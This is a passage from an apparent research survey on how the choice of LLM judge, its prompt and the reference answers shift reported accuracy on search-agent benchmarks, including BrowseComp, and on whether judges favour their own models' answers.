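The grade for an incomplete list can depend on how the agent phrases it. If the reference is "Malia and Sasha", the reply "Malia" is incorrect. But if the agent says that there are two children, that one is Malia, and that it isn't sure about the other, the reply counts as not attempted. On BrowseComp, both replies would be graded incorrect.

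Much of the inconsistency that Haas and colleagues saw came from answers that could be graded as either wrong or declined. One question asks how many years Burt, a character in the TV series *Severance*, worked in his department. The reference answer is 7, and a model replied that the show never states the exact number. That reply could be a refusal to guess or a false claim about the show. In another case, a model said it couldn't find the footballer in the question and suggested that his name might be slightly different.

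The researchers added more examples of declined answers to the prompt so that the judge would consistently mark them as not attempted. For example, a reply that the agent can't find any information about Obama's children counts as not attempted, while a flat statement that he has no children is incorrect. Together, the changes lengthened the prompt from 963 to 1,124 words. The researchers report a change in score only for the numeric ranges, so the effect of the new rules on hedging and declined answers is unknown.

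### Long reports with no clear final answer

Some search agents write a report of several pages when the question asks only for a name. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* tested Anthropic's and Google's research products on 60 BrowseComp questions, with GPT-4o as the judge, and both scored zero. The researchers noticed that these systems often wrote long reports, which BrowseComp's grading penalises.

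It's unclear how much of the zero score comes from the format. The questions are very hard, and the researchers did not count how many reports contained the right answer somewhere. They ran a more direct test on their own agent, which normally replies in BrowseComp's set format. On a sample of 20 questions, it got five right. When they removed the formatting step and let the agent write freely, it got none right. But that step also has the model review all its evidence and settle on an answer, so removing it may have made the answers themselves worse.

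The agent's program also fills in missing or malformed fields. If there is no readable exact answer, it writes "Unknown", and the judge will mark the response incorrect whatever the explanation contains. This failure was rare, as 59 of the 60 test responses had no missing or malformed fields.

In *Grading the Grader*, Zheng and Hsu (2026) measured the effect of long output using a data-analysis agent called LAMBDA. Each of the 153 tasks has a single number as its answer. LAMBDA's designers built it for conversation, so it tends to end by suggesting next steps. In one case it correctly computed 4.4 but then added a numbered list of suggestions, which made the result hard to pick out from the other numbers. Whenever the researchers' program could not find a clear answer, it prompted the agent to reply with only a single number.

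A human read the full transcripts and found that the agent got 72 tasks right. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 70 of those 72 when it could see the replies to the follow-up request, and 25 when it saw only the agent's first replies. It accepted none of the 81 wrong answers in either condition, so the long output caused only wrong rejections.

The comparison probably overstates how much of the problem is due to the judge. The human labels cover the whole transcript, including the follow-up, and some of the first replies may not have contained the answer yet. These are also data-analysis tasks, whereas BrowseComp's reply format includes a separate exact answer.

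Length by itself seems to do less harm. In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) trained a small model to answer factual questions, and one version of the training doubled the length of its answers. The word-overlap score fell from 39.5 to 29.1, but the judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, marked about as many answers correct as before (37.5% against 37.0%). A judge can usually grade a long answer correctly if the part that answers the question is identifiable.

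### Wrong and outdated reference answers

Reference answers are sometimes wrong. When Haas and colleagues compared SimpleQA's references with other sources, they corrected some of them and removed 101 of 1,218 questions because the question was ambiguous or the sources supported more than one answer. They also removed 44 numeric questions on which the sources differed by more than 5%.

Other references were correct when written but have since become outdated. If someone wrote a question about the men's marathon world record in early 2023, the reference would be Eliud Kipchoge. Kelvin Kiptum broke the record that October. A search agent that read the news in November would answer "Kiptum", and a judge that followed the reference would mark it wrong. This problem particularly affects search agents because they read current pages.

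The pages can also be out of date. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark on South Korean fire-safety law, where a 2022 reform split the main code in two. Search engines often still ranked the old version highest, so the researchers gave their systems a fixed collection of laws as of 30 April 2025. The laws in that collection match the benchmark's references, but an agent searching the live web after a later amendment could find a newer rule than the one in the reference.

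When the reference answer is wrong, judges can disagree about a correct answer. One may follow the reference and reject the answer, while another relies on its own knowledge and accepts it. BrowseComp's rules require judges to follow the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* tested this behavior by replacing reference answers and found that judges don't reliably follow them, and that some grade from their own knowledge instead.

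A judge that overrides the reference answer can correctly accept a right answer when the reference is wrong, but it will also accept wrong answers that match its own errors, such as common misconceptions. Two judges can disagree on such answers because one follows the reference more closely or because their background knowledge differs.

### Verdicts that a program cannot read

The judge's verdict is text that a program has to turn into a score, and researchers try to make this easy. Chae and colleagues ask the judge for a single character, 1 or 0. The judges in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* return their verdict in a fixed data format, and the program treats "true" and "True" as the same.

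If the program still can't read the verdict, it needs a preset default. Aji and colleagues count the answer as incorrect. Li and colleagues use a second judge to check whether the agent's searches stayed within its instructions, but they don't penalize the agent if that judge's output is malformed.

Suppose a judge returns 10 unreadable verdicts out of 1,000, and three of those answers are right. Counting all ten as incorrect lowers the reported accuracy by 0.3 percentage points compared with a judge that makes the same judgments but formats them properly. The first judge would look slightly stricter only because of its formatting. Counting unreadable verdicts separately from rejections, or asking the judge again, would avoid this.

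### Equally accurate judges, different errors

GLM-5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were about equally accurate but made different kinds of error, which was not unusual in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*. The study's 60 setups had a mean accuracy of 96.5% and a minimum of 92.7%. But more detailed prompts lowered what the study calls leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and changing the judge moved it by up to 56.1 points.

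Both results can hold because the study defines leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are wrong acceptances, not as a general tendency to mark doubtful answers correct. The calculation excludes the judge's correct verdicts. A judge that makes two errors on 600 answers, both wrong acceptances, has a leniency of 100%, but its reported accuracy is only a third of a percentage point too high.

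The table below uses the study's error counts to show how the errors behind these percentages change a score. The last column is the number of wrong acceptances minus the number of wrong rejections, divided by the total number of verdicts (12,000 for each prompt and 3,600 for each model).

| Setup | Judge's accuracy | Leniency | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections | Effect on reported accuracy |
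|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten judges, short prompt | 96.6% | 81.3% | 330 | 76 | +2.1 points |
| All ten judges, long prompt | 96.0% | 52.4% | 249 | 226 | +0.2 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, all prompts | 94.1% | 97.2% | 208 | 6 | +5.6 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, all prompts | 95.6% | 41.1% | 65 | 93 | −0.8 points |

The long prompt adds detailed rules, a step-by-step procedure and more examples to the short one. With the long prompt, the judges made 81 fewer wrong acceptances and 150 more wrong rejections. They made more errors overall, but the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out, so the reported accuracy was closer to the true accuracy.

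The prompt affected some judges much more than others. The long prompt raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's wrong rejections from 4 to 54, while its wrong acceptances went from 19 to 22. Claude Sonnet 5's leniency hardly changed. Reasoning effort had no clear effect on accuracy or leniency for the judges as a group.

The choice of model mattered more than the prompt. As judges, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra differ by only 1.5 points in accuracy, but the scores they would report for these answers differ by 6.4 points. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never rejected a right answer but accepted many wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, so part of the gap might come from Gemini 3.7 Flash favoring a model from its own family.

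When at least 90% of the judge setups agreed on an answer, the researchers took the majority verdict as the correct label. They labeled only the other 47 answers by hand. When nearly all the judges make the same error, that error therefore counts as correct, and any judge that got the answer right is marked wrong. This probably makes the mean accuracy of 96.5% somewhat too high.

Rewording a judge's instruction may change its grades less than adding new rules does. Gan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 grade 500 answers twice, the second time with a reworded instruction, and it gave the same grade to 97.4% of them. Some of the other 13 grades might have changed even if the instruction had stayed the same.

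A judge can also err mostly by rejecting correct answers. Chae and colleagues had GPT-4o grade its own answers to questions about fire-safety law against official replies from South Korea's National Fire Agency. Two of the researchers then graded answers by hand. GPT-4o and the humans both accepted 61.2% of the answers and both rejected 27.1%. GPT-4o wrongly rejected another 10.8% and wrongly accepted 0.9%. Its accuracy was therefore 62.1% by its own grading and 72.0% by the humans' grading. It accepted 85% of the right answers and about 3% of the wrong ones.

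These answers are much longer than a name or a date, so they can differ from the reference in more ways. Chae and colleagues found that most wrong rejections happened when the official reply was short and GPT-4o's answer contained more detail, even though the prompt's "sufficiently comprehensive" criterion encourages judges to reject answers that leave something out.

In one example, someone asks whether any part of an open-air vehicle ramp is exempt from needing fire detectors. The official reply says the ramp may fall under an exemption for places such as barns, where moving air stops a detector from working, and recommends asking the local fire station. GPT-4o's answer lists eight exemptions from the same standard, including the one about barns. The judge rejected this answer, but the humans accepted it. The humans' view isn't obviously better, because the answer never says which of the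 eight exemptions applies to a ramp.

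## How far does accuracy move when one judge replaces another?

The direct way to measure the shift is to have each judge grade the same answers and compare the resulting accuracies. Researchers who build search benchmarks often publish other figures instead, such as how often two judges agree or how closely a judge's verdicts match human ones. Those figures can bound the shift, but they don't give its size or direction.

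### GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B on BrowseComp-Plus

Chen and colleagues scored the same 36 runs with two judges, GPT-4.1 for their main results and Qwen3-32B in an appendix. The runs, on 830 questions, come from 11 models with different search tools and, for some models, different levels of reasoning effort. Both judges are also among the 11 models.

Qwen3-32B gave a higher score than GPT-4.1 on 32 runs, a lower score on three and the same score on one. On average, its scores were 0.64 percentage points higher. The largest increase was for OpenAI's o3 with the stronger search tool, from 63.49% to 65.90%, a net gain of 20 accepted answers. The largest decrease was 0.12 points, or about one answer. If the judges differed only because of random variation between reruns, decreases would be about as common as increases, so Qwen3-32B is very probably more lenient on these answers.

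The change was larger for better agents:

| Accuracy with GPT-4.1 as judge | Runs | Average change with Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Under 12% | 12 | +0.18 points |
| 13% to 38% | 19 | +0.67 points |
| Over 42% | 5 | +1.62 points |

We would expect this pattern if the judges disagree mainly about right answers, because strong agents give more of them. The averages are consistent with Qwen3-32B accepting about 3 more of every 100 right answers than GPT-4.1 and almost no more wrong ones. If so, GPT-4.1 is slightly too strict, and Qwen3-32B's scores are closer to the true accuracy.

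But a strong agent's wrong answers may also be closer to the reference than a weak agent's, which would give a lenient judge more near misses to accept. In that case, Qwen3-32B is too lenient and GPT-4.1's scores are more accurate. The scores alone don't show which answers the two judges graded differently. Grading those answers by hand would settle the question, and there may be only a few dozen per run.

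Another experiment in the paper suggests that GPT-4.1, as a judge, wrongly rejects fewer than 3% of right answers. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the documents that contain the evidence and had it answer without searching. GPT-4.1 also judged the answers, accepting 93.49% and rejecting 54. Annotators reviewed all 54 and attributed every wrong answer to GPT-4.1's reasoning. If the judge had wrongly rejected 3% of right answers, about 24 of the 54 would have been right.

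This suggests that Qwen3-32B is too generous, but the evidence is weak. The annotators were mainly checking whether the documents supported the reference answers. A model given the right pages may also match the wording of the reference answers more closely than a search agent does, which would make its answers easier to grade.

The paper's other human checks reveal less about the judge. Fourteen students spent over 400 hours checking documents for the benchmark, and in spot checks they agreed with each other more than 80% of the time. They were assessing whether a document supports a clue in the question, so that figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the judge's verdicts. Chen and colleagues report only that, on manual inspection, the language-model judges handled answers formatted differently from the reference better than string matching did. They don't report how often the judges' verdicts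 matched human ones.

Replacing the judge can also change the measured benefit of a better search tool. When o3 moves from plain keyword search to the stronger search tool, its accuracy rises by 14.2 points with GPT-4.1 as the judge and by 15.4 points with Qwen3-32B. For GPT-5, the gains are almost the same, at 14.2 points with GPT-4.1 and 14.1 points with Qwen3-32B.

### String matching as a third grader

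The same appendix gives scores from a string rule that accepts any response containing the reference answer. This is looser than exact match because the response can also contain other text.

Replacing GPT-4.1 with this string-matching rule changes scores more than replacing it with Qwen3-32B. The rule gives a lower score on 27 of the 36 runs, and GPT-5 with the stronger search tool drops from 70.12% to 65.18%. It gives a higher score on six runs, four of them from Search-R1, an open-weight model trained specifically to search. Search-R1's best score rises from 10.36% under GPT-4.1 to 11.81% under string matching.

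The string rule is too strict for most agents and perhaps too lenient for one. It marks correct paraphrases wrong, but gives credit to a response that mentions the reference answer only to reject it. Under this rule, GPT-5 loses 4.9 points and Search-R1 gains 1.5, so the difference between their scores changes by more than 6 points. Switching between the two language-model judges changes that difference by less than one point.

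Chen and colleagues call the three methods consistent, which is fair for telling apart agents with 10% and 70% accuracy. A researcher testing whether a new training method adds two points should be more careful, because switching between these two judges can change a score by that much.

### Why another pair of judges could differ more

A small shift between two judges shows that those two have similar standards on those answers, but another pair could be much further apart. Aji and colleagues saw overall accuracy move by at most 0.8 points when they replaced self-judging with fixed judges. In the study of Humanity's Last Exam described earlier, which compared ten judges, the reported accuracy of the same short answers would differ by 6.4 points depending on whether Gemini 3.7 Flash or GPT-5.6 Terra judged them.

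The kind of question probably explains part of this. Humanity's Last Exam includes technical questions whose answers can be hard to compare, while a BrowseComp answer is usually a name, a title or a date. The number of judges also matters, because the gap between the most lenient and the strictest will be larger among ten judges than between two, even if all the judges come from the same pool. Trying only one other judge is therefore a weak test of whether a score depends on the judge.

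### Nine judges against human labels

In *EvoBrowseComp*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared LLM judges with human experts to choose a judge for their benchmark of 400 English and 400 Chinese questions, which AI agents wrote from recent web pages. Two experts separately labelled the same 800 answers, drawn at random from the main experiments, and then discussed those they disagreed on. Five models also graded these answers, four of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, giving nine judge settings.

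The paper reports Spearman's correlation between each judge's verdicts and the human labels. This usually measures how well two rankings match, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Judge | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 0.864 | 0.847 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.824 | 0.803 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.812 | 0.828 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.730 | 0.843 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.830 | not tested |

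Reasoning helped two of the models and hurt the other two. For Kimi-K2.6, it made nearly as much difference as the gap between the best and worst judges. A paper that names only its judge model therefore omits a setting that can matter nearly as much as the choice of model.

Wang and colleagues chose GLM-5 without reasoning because it had the highest correlation. But a correlation doesn't show how far a judge's score is from the human one. When every verdict is either correct or incorrect, Spearman's correlation *r* reduces to a formula in the true accuracy *p*, the reported accuracy *A* and the slope *J* defined earlier:

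*r* = *J* · √( *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*A*(1 − *A*)) )

Both kinds of mistake lower *J* and so usually lower *r*, but they can cancel each other out in the score. Judges with the same correlation can therefore report quite different accuracies.

Suppose the experts marked 240 of the 800 answers correct, for a true accuracy of 30%. This is close to the average score for English questions in the paper when models could search. Four invented judges might then perform like this:

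| Judge | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections | Correlation | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 23 | 23 | 0.86 | 30.0% |
| Lenient | 52 | 0 | 0.86 | 36.5% |
| Strict | 0 | 46 | 0.86 | 24.3% |
| Careless but balanced | 45 | 45 | 0.73 | 30.0% |

The first three judges have about the same correlation as GLM-5, yet their scores span 12 points. The careless judge has the same correlation as Kimi-K2.6 without reasoning and makes almost twice as many mistakes as the balanced judge, but it reports exactly the right accuracy. That would be luck and might not happen again with another set of answers. A higher correlation narrows the range of possible errors. At a true accuracy of 30%, a judge with a correlation of 0.864 can overstate the score by at most about 6.5 points, compared with about 14.6 points for a judge with a correlation of 0.730.

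Under the same assumption, a correlation of 0.864 corresponds to roughly 45 to 52 mistakes in a judge's 800 verdicts, or around 6%. This is a fairly high error rate for short answers, and higher than the shifts on BrowseComp-Plus might suggest, although a shift reflects only the mistakes that don't cancel out. Because the nine sets of verdicts cover the same 800 answers, comparing how many answers each judge accepted with how many the experts accepted would also have given the shift directly.

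GLM-5 is also one of the models under test. With search tools, it scored 39.2% on the English questions, behind two Claude models and Qwen3.5-397B. The correlation pools answers from many models, so it can't show whether GLM-5 grades its own answers the same way it grades the others. Wang and colleagues also used the same 800 answers to measure nine settings and pick the best one, so GLM-5's correlation might be slightly lower on a fresh sample.

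### Three judges on 610,500 answers

The largest comparison in this area, in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), measures only agreement. The researchers tested how well 11 models use documents found by a search tool. Each model receives a question with up to 100 documents, or none, and gives a short answer, but doesn't plan a series of searches as a search agent does. The researchers used 500 questions from each of three public collections and varied the number of documents, their order and the search tool.

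Three smaller models from different developers acted as judges: GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. All three are also among the 11 models under test. They graded 610,500 answers against the references, with these results:

| Pair of judges | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.6% | 0.887 |
| GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.6% | 0.807 |
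| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.1% | 0.797 |

The mean agreement is 91.8%. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, is 0.83.

Given these figures, replacing GPT-5-mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash could change the accuracy over all answers by at most 5.4 points, and replacing Gemini with Haiku could change it by at most 9.9.

When three judges give yes-or-no verdicts and don't all agree, exactly one of them is outvoted. We can therefore use the three agreement rates to calculate the share of answers on which each judge was alone: about 7.0% for Haiku, 3.0% for Gemini and 2.5% for GPT-5-mini. The judges split on about one in eight answers, and Haiku was the one outvoted in more than half of those cases.

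It is harder to tell whether Haiku was stricter or more lenient, because the published figures don't include each judge's acceptance rate. Kappa depends on those rates, so the gap between them can be estimated. Haiku's rate appears to differ from those of the other two judges by 4 or 5 percentage points, but the figures are consistent with either a higher or a lower rate. Rounding in the third decimal place could also account for most of the estimated difference.

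The agreement rates may also overstate how often the judges agree on the answers that need a judge. Cao and colleagues accept any answer that contains a reference answer word for word, and use the judges' majority vote only for the rest. But the agreement figures seem to include the answers that string matching had already accepted, because 610,500 is exactly the number of answers that 11 models would give to 1,500 questions in 37 setups. Most of those accepted answers should be easy to judge, so the judges probably disagreed on a larger share of the remaining ones.

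### Judges of answers and judges of refusals

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) studied whether models search when searching can't help. Half of their 1,188 questions can't be answered because they ask about the unknown future, rest on a false premise or leave out something essential, such as which Georgia is meant. A model gets credit on these for declining to answer or pointing out the problem.

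When a question has an answer, the judge compares the response with a reference, using a prompt adapted from SimpleQA's. When a question has no answer, the judge decides whether the model actually declined to answer. The usual judge is GPT-4o-mini, which is also one of the models under test.

To check the grading, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 4 models grade responses from GPT-4o-mini. On average, two judges agreed on 89.4% of the answers and on 92.3% of the decisions about abstention. If the first figure covers only two grades, correct and incorrect, the three judges were split on about 16% of the answers. But the prompt keeps SimpleQA's third grade, "not attempted". When one judge chooses "incorrect" and another chooses "not attempted", their disagreement doesn't affect accuracy, so the share of answers that could change the score may be smaller.

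Xie and colleagues also had one person grade 100 responses to unanswerable questions. The person agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 84. Of the other 16, there were 10 where only the judge gave the model credit for holding back and 6 where only the person did, so the judge's score was 4 points higher. If both kinds of disagreement were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 45% of the time, so the true shift could easily be zero or twice as large.

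The researchers call this bias conservative and argue that it doesn't favour any particular model. But the judge gave credit more often than the person did, so it was, if anything, lenient. All 100 responses came from one model, so the sample can't show how the judge grades other models.

The paper's main finding is that search, averaged over nine models, raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered the score on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. The 7-point drop is less than half the judge's 16% rate of disagreement with the person. The same judge graded both conditions, so most of its bias should cancel. It would not cancel if models phrase their doubts differently after searching, for example by giving an answer with a caveat, because such responses are the hardest to classify.

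### Longer answers leave more to the judge

When the reference is short, the shift comes from the few answers on which reasonable judges can differ. Let *d* be the share of such answers, and let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the shares of them that the first and second judge accept. If the judges agree on everything else, the shift is:

*A*₂ − *A*₁ = *d* · (*a*₂ − *a*₁)

Suppose one judge accepts 40% of doubtful answers and another accepts 70%. If 8% of answers are doubtful, which is about the share of contested answers in the study of Humanity's Last Exam, replacing the first judge with the second raises reported accuracy by 2.4 points. If 40% are doubtful, the same replacement raises it by 12 points, even though neither judge has become more lenient.

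Even answers of a paragraph or two are harder to grade than shorter ones. For example, GPT-4o scored fire-safety answers 9.9 points lower than human graders did in the study by Chae and colleagues.

Long research reports usually have no single reference answer, so researchers often grade them with a rubric, a list of things that a good report should do. The rubric rarely specifies how fully a report must do each one. If a report should explain the main risks of a treatment, one judge may accept a sentence that names two risks while another requires an explanation of each. A longer rubric averages out random errors, but a judge that is lenient on every item will still give a higher total.

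In *Autorubric*, two judges agreed on the order of three systems for only 15 of 65 questions. Two judges who ranked the systems at random, without ties, would agree on about 11, because three systems can be ordered in six ways. The systems may have been almost equally good on many questions, so the low agreement doesn't show that the judges were guessing. But a judge's ranking on a single question is weak evidence of which report is better.

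In *REFLECT*, judges detected fewer than 55% of the failures that researchers had planted. A judge that misses this many will score many flawed reports too high. The size of the error depends on which failures the judge detects, and another judge may detect different ones. Short answers are easier to judge because the judge can compare them with a reference answer.

Changing the scoring method can have a similar effect. Cao and colleagues include questions from a company's help centre, which need longer answers, and normally score them by counting how many word pairs from the reference appear in the answer. For 50 of these questions, they instead had Claude Sonnet 4.5 split each reference answer into separate facts, and the three judges decided which facts the model's answer covered. They then ranked the 11 models on three measures of how reliably a model uses retrieved documents. The correlations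 between the old and new rankings were 0.79, 0.59 and 0.45. This test changed the scoring method rather than the judge, and it measured reliability rather than accuracy, but it shows that a long reference answer does little by itself to determine the result.

### The size of the effect in each study

The table separates measured changes in accuracy from figures that show only agreement. A plus sign means that the second judge named gave the higher score or, in a comparison with humans, that the LLM judge did.

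| Study | Type of answer | Judges | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Short, 36 runs on 830 questions | GPT-4.1, then Qwen3-32B | Accuracy moved by −0.12 to +2.41 points, +0.64 on average |
| Aji and colleagues | Short, 423 questions | Self-judging, then fixed judges | Overall accuracy moved by at most 0.8 points |
| *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* | Short, 600 questions, no search | Two of ten judges | Accuracies 6.4 points apart |
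| Wang and colleagues | Short, 800 answers | Nine settings against two experts | Correlation of 0.730 to 0.864, shift not reported |
| Cao and colleagues | Short, 610,500 answers | Three judges | Agreement of 90.1% to 94.6%, so a shift of at most 9.9 points |
| Xie and colleagues | Short, from one model | Three judges | Mean agreement of 89.4%, shift not reported |
| Xie and colleagues | 100 replies to unanswerable questions | GPT-4o-mini against one person | Agreement of 84%, score +4 points |
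| Chae and colleagues | Paragraphs on fire-safety law | GPT-4o against human graders | Accuracy −9.9 points |
| *Autorubric* | Long reports | Two judges | Same order of three systems on 15 of 65 questions |
| *REFLECT* | Long reports | Several judges | Under 55% of planted failures detected |

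## Do models grade their own answers more generously?

A judge shows self-preference when it rates its own answers higher than their quality warrants, and family preference when it does the same for answers from models in the same family. Researchers have often found both in tasks where the judge has no reference answer, such as choosing the better of two essays. Two recent studies looked for them in short answers checked against a reference, and neither found a clear effect.

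### A strong model's answers may deserve high marks

If a judge rates its own answers above other models' answers, it may be biased, or its answers may be better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show how badly confusing the two can distort a measurement. They collected answers to 194 open-ended prompts from four families of open-weight models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). A judge from each family picked the better answer in every pairing of families, with each pair shown in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments. No judge graded its own answers, so the study measures only whether judges favor their own family.

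The Qwen and Yi judges each scored their own family's answers about 7.6 points higher than the other three judges scored the same answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62.0% of the available credit, compared with 54.4% from the other judges, and the Yi judge gave Yi answers 49.7%, compared with 42.1%. Comparing each judge's scores for its own family with its scores for other families hides this similarity, because the other judges also scored Qwen's answers higher than Yi's. On that comparison, the Qwen judge scored its own family 16 points higher (62.0% against an average of 46.0%), while the Yi judge scored its own family slightly lower (49.7% against 50.1%).

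Awuni and colleagues write the average credit that judge family *j* gives candidate family *c* as:

*P*(*j*, *c*) = 0.5 + *b*(*c*) + *γ*(*j*, *c*)

Here *b* is the general strength of the candidate's answers and *γ* is the extra credit from this particular judge. The difference between the credit a judge gives its own family and the credit it gives the others is 4/3 · (*b* + *γ*), which mixes strength with favouritism. The difference between the credit a family gets from its own judge and the credit it gets from the other judges is 4/3 · *γ*, because the strength cancels. The first measure correlated at 0.95 with each family's strength. On the second, judges from all four families favoured their own, by 6.7 points on average, ranging from 3.4 for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

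In that design every judge gives the same total credit, so no judge can be more lenient than another. When judges instead mark each answer correct or incorrect, a lenient judge accepts more of everyone's answers, including its own. Measuring self-preference then requires comparing the judge with an outside judge on both its own answers and a rival's. Suppose a judge accepts 32% of its own answers and 22% of a rival's, while an outside judge accepts 30% and 20%. The judge is 2 points more generous to both, so it shows leniency but no self-preference. If it accepted only 20.5% of the rival's answers, it would favor its own by 1.5 points.

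Even this comparison can mislead when one model is much stronger. Suppose the judge accepts 99% of right answers from any model, an outside judge accepts 95%, and neither accepts any wrong ones. If 60% of the judge's own answers are right, it scores itself 2.4 points higher than the outside judge does. It scores a rival that is right 20% of the time only 0.8 points higher. The 1.6-point difference looks like self-preference, even though the judge grades both models the same way. To avoid this error, researchers have to compare the judges' acceptance rates separately for right and wrong answers.

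### Tests on questions with known answers

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven models compare their own answers with those of seven others on maths problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. The judges did not see the correct answers, but the researchers had them and could tell when a model was right to prefer its own answer.

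When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own solution to a maths problem over another and only one of the two was right, its own was right about 97% of the time. But when its own solution was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time, and 73% of the time on multiple-choice questions. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers but were more likely to prefer their own answer when it was wrong. Having the judge write out longer reasoning before its verdict made it less likely to choose its own wrong answers.

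This may have little to do with who wrote the answer. A model that gets a problem wrong is probably a poor judge of that problem and might choose a wrong solution from anyone. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The competing, better answer stayed the same. Self-preference is then the difference between two probabilities:

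self-preference = *P*(judge picks its own wrong answer) − *P*(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

On reading-comprehension questions, Llama 4 Scout picked its own wrong answers with an average probability of 35.3%, only 6.5 points higher than for other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B picked its own wrong answers with a probability of 30.0%, 6.5 points lower than for other models' wrong answers.

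Roytburg and colleagues reran the experiments of four earlier papers, with 16 models and nine datasets. On average, their control explained 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. Some effects stayed large, such as Gemma-2-9B's self-preference on open-ended prompts, which fell from 43.5 points to 22.9. Many older estimates are therefore probably much too high, but some judges do seem to favour their own answers.

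### Human raters as a measure of quality

Open-ended tasks have no correct answer to check, so researchers need another estimate of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses the judgments of independent models and measures how much higher a judge scores its own responses than the independent models do. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) used human ratings. Nine models each responded to 596 question-answering and summarisation prompts, and three trained raters scored every response on qualities such as completeness and factual correctness. The nine models also scored the responses.

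The researchers then fitted a regression, which in simplified form is:

judge's score = judge's baseline + *β* · human score + *γ* (if the response is its own) + *λ* (if a sibling wrote it)

The baseline accounts for the judge's general leniency, and *β* measures how closely its scores follow the human scores. After adjusting for these, *γ* measures the judge's preference for its own answers, and *λ* measures its preference for answers from models in its family.

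GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own responses more generously, while two older Claude models showed almost no such bias. Llama 3 8B scored its own responses more harshly, especially for faithfulness to the source text. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, at around 0.02 when most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, but that is about as large as the gap between some of the leading models.

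For GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-preference was higher on factual and logical correctness than on most other qualities. Correctness is the closest of these qualities to what a BrowseComp judge assesses, but the judges in this study, unlike BrowseComp judges, had no reference answer.

Noisy human scores could make these estimates too high. If the raters miss some of a response's strengths, the regression does not fully adjust for quality, and a strong model that correctly gives its own responses higher scores looks biased. This is a real risk here because the two models with the clearest self-preference, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were among the strongest. To check for this, Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with average scores from judges in other model families and got similar results.

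### Medical answers ranked by eight models

The largest recent effect comes from medicine. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions that practising doctors had submitted to a medical search service. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, without seeing who wrote them. For each answer the researchers calculated:

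self-preference = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from its own judge

Rank 1 is best, so a positive number means that the model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. All eight models ranked their own answers higher, by 1.22 places on average. The difference was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 places. It ranked its own answers about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them about 4.7. The difference was smallest for Qwen 3.8 27B, at 0.32 places.

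Counting how often a judge preferred its own answer would give very different results. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also put Opus first overall, and its self-preference was 0.97 places. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answer above only 18.8% of its competitors, but still placed itself slightly higher than the other judges did.

The result also depends on whether judges rank or score the answers. The judges also scored each answer from 0 to 5 on five criteria. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower. This may be because it scores all answers harshly, which would lower its scores but not affect its rankings, since every judge has the same eight places to assign.

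The effect persisted, at 1.26 places on 100 questions, when the researchers removed the scoring criteria. It was about half as large, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, when the models ranked simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient.

Two models from the same developer ranked that developer's answers an average of 1.27 places higher than other developers' models did. This average includes each model's rankings of its own answers, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from favoring the developer's other model. Doctors did not finish checking the rankings, so nobody knows whether a model's rankings of its own answers were closer to a doctor's opinion than those of the other seven judges. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol could be right about some of its own answers and the other seven judges wrong.

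### Long answers checked against a document

*FACTS Grounding* comes closer to grading against a reference. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models a request and a document of up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments), and asked for a long answer based only on the document. Three judges decided whether the document supported every claim in the answer. The researchers report that the judges rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than those of other models.

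That comparison doesn't fully adjust for quality, but the published scores allow a stricter one. For each of the three models that also served as judges, the table shows the share of its answers that each judge accepted, averaged over the benchmark's public and private prompts.

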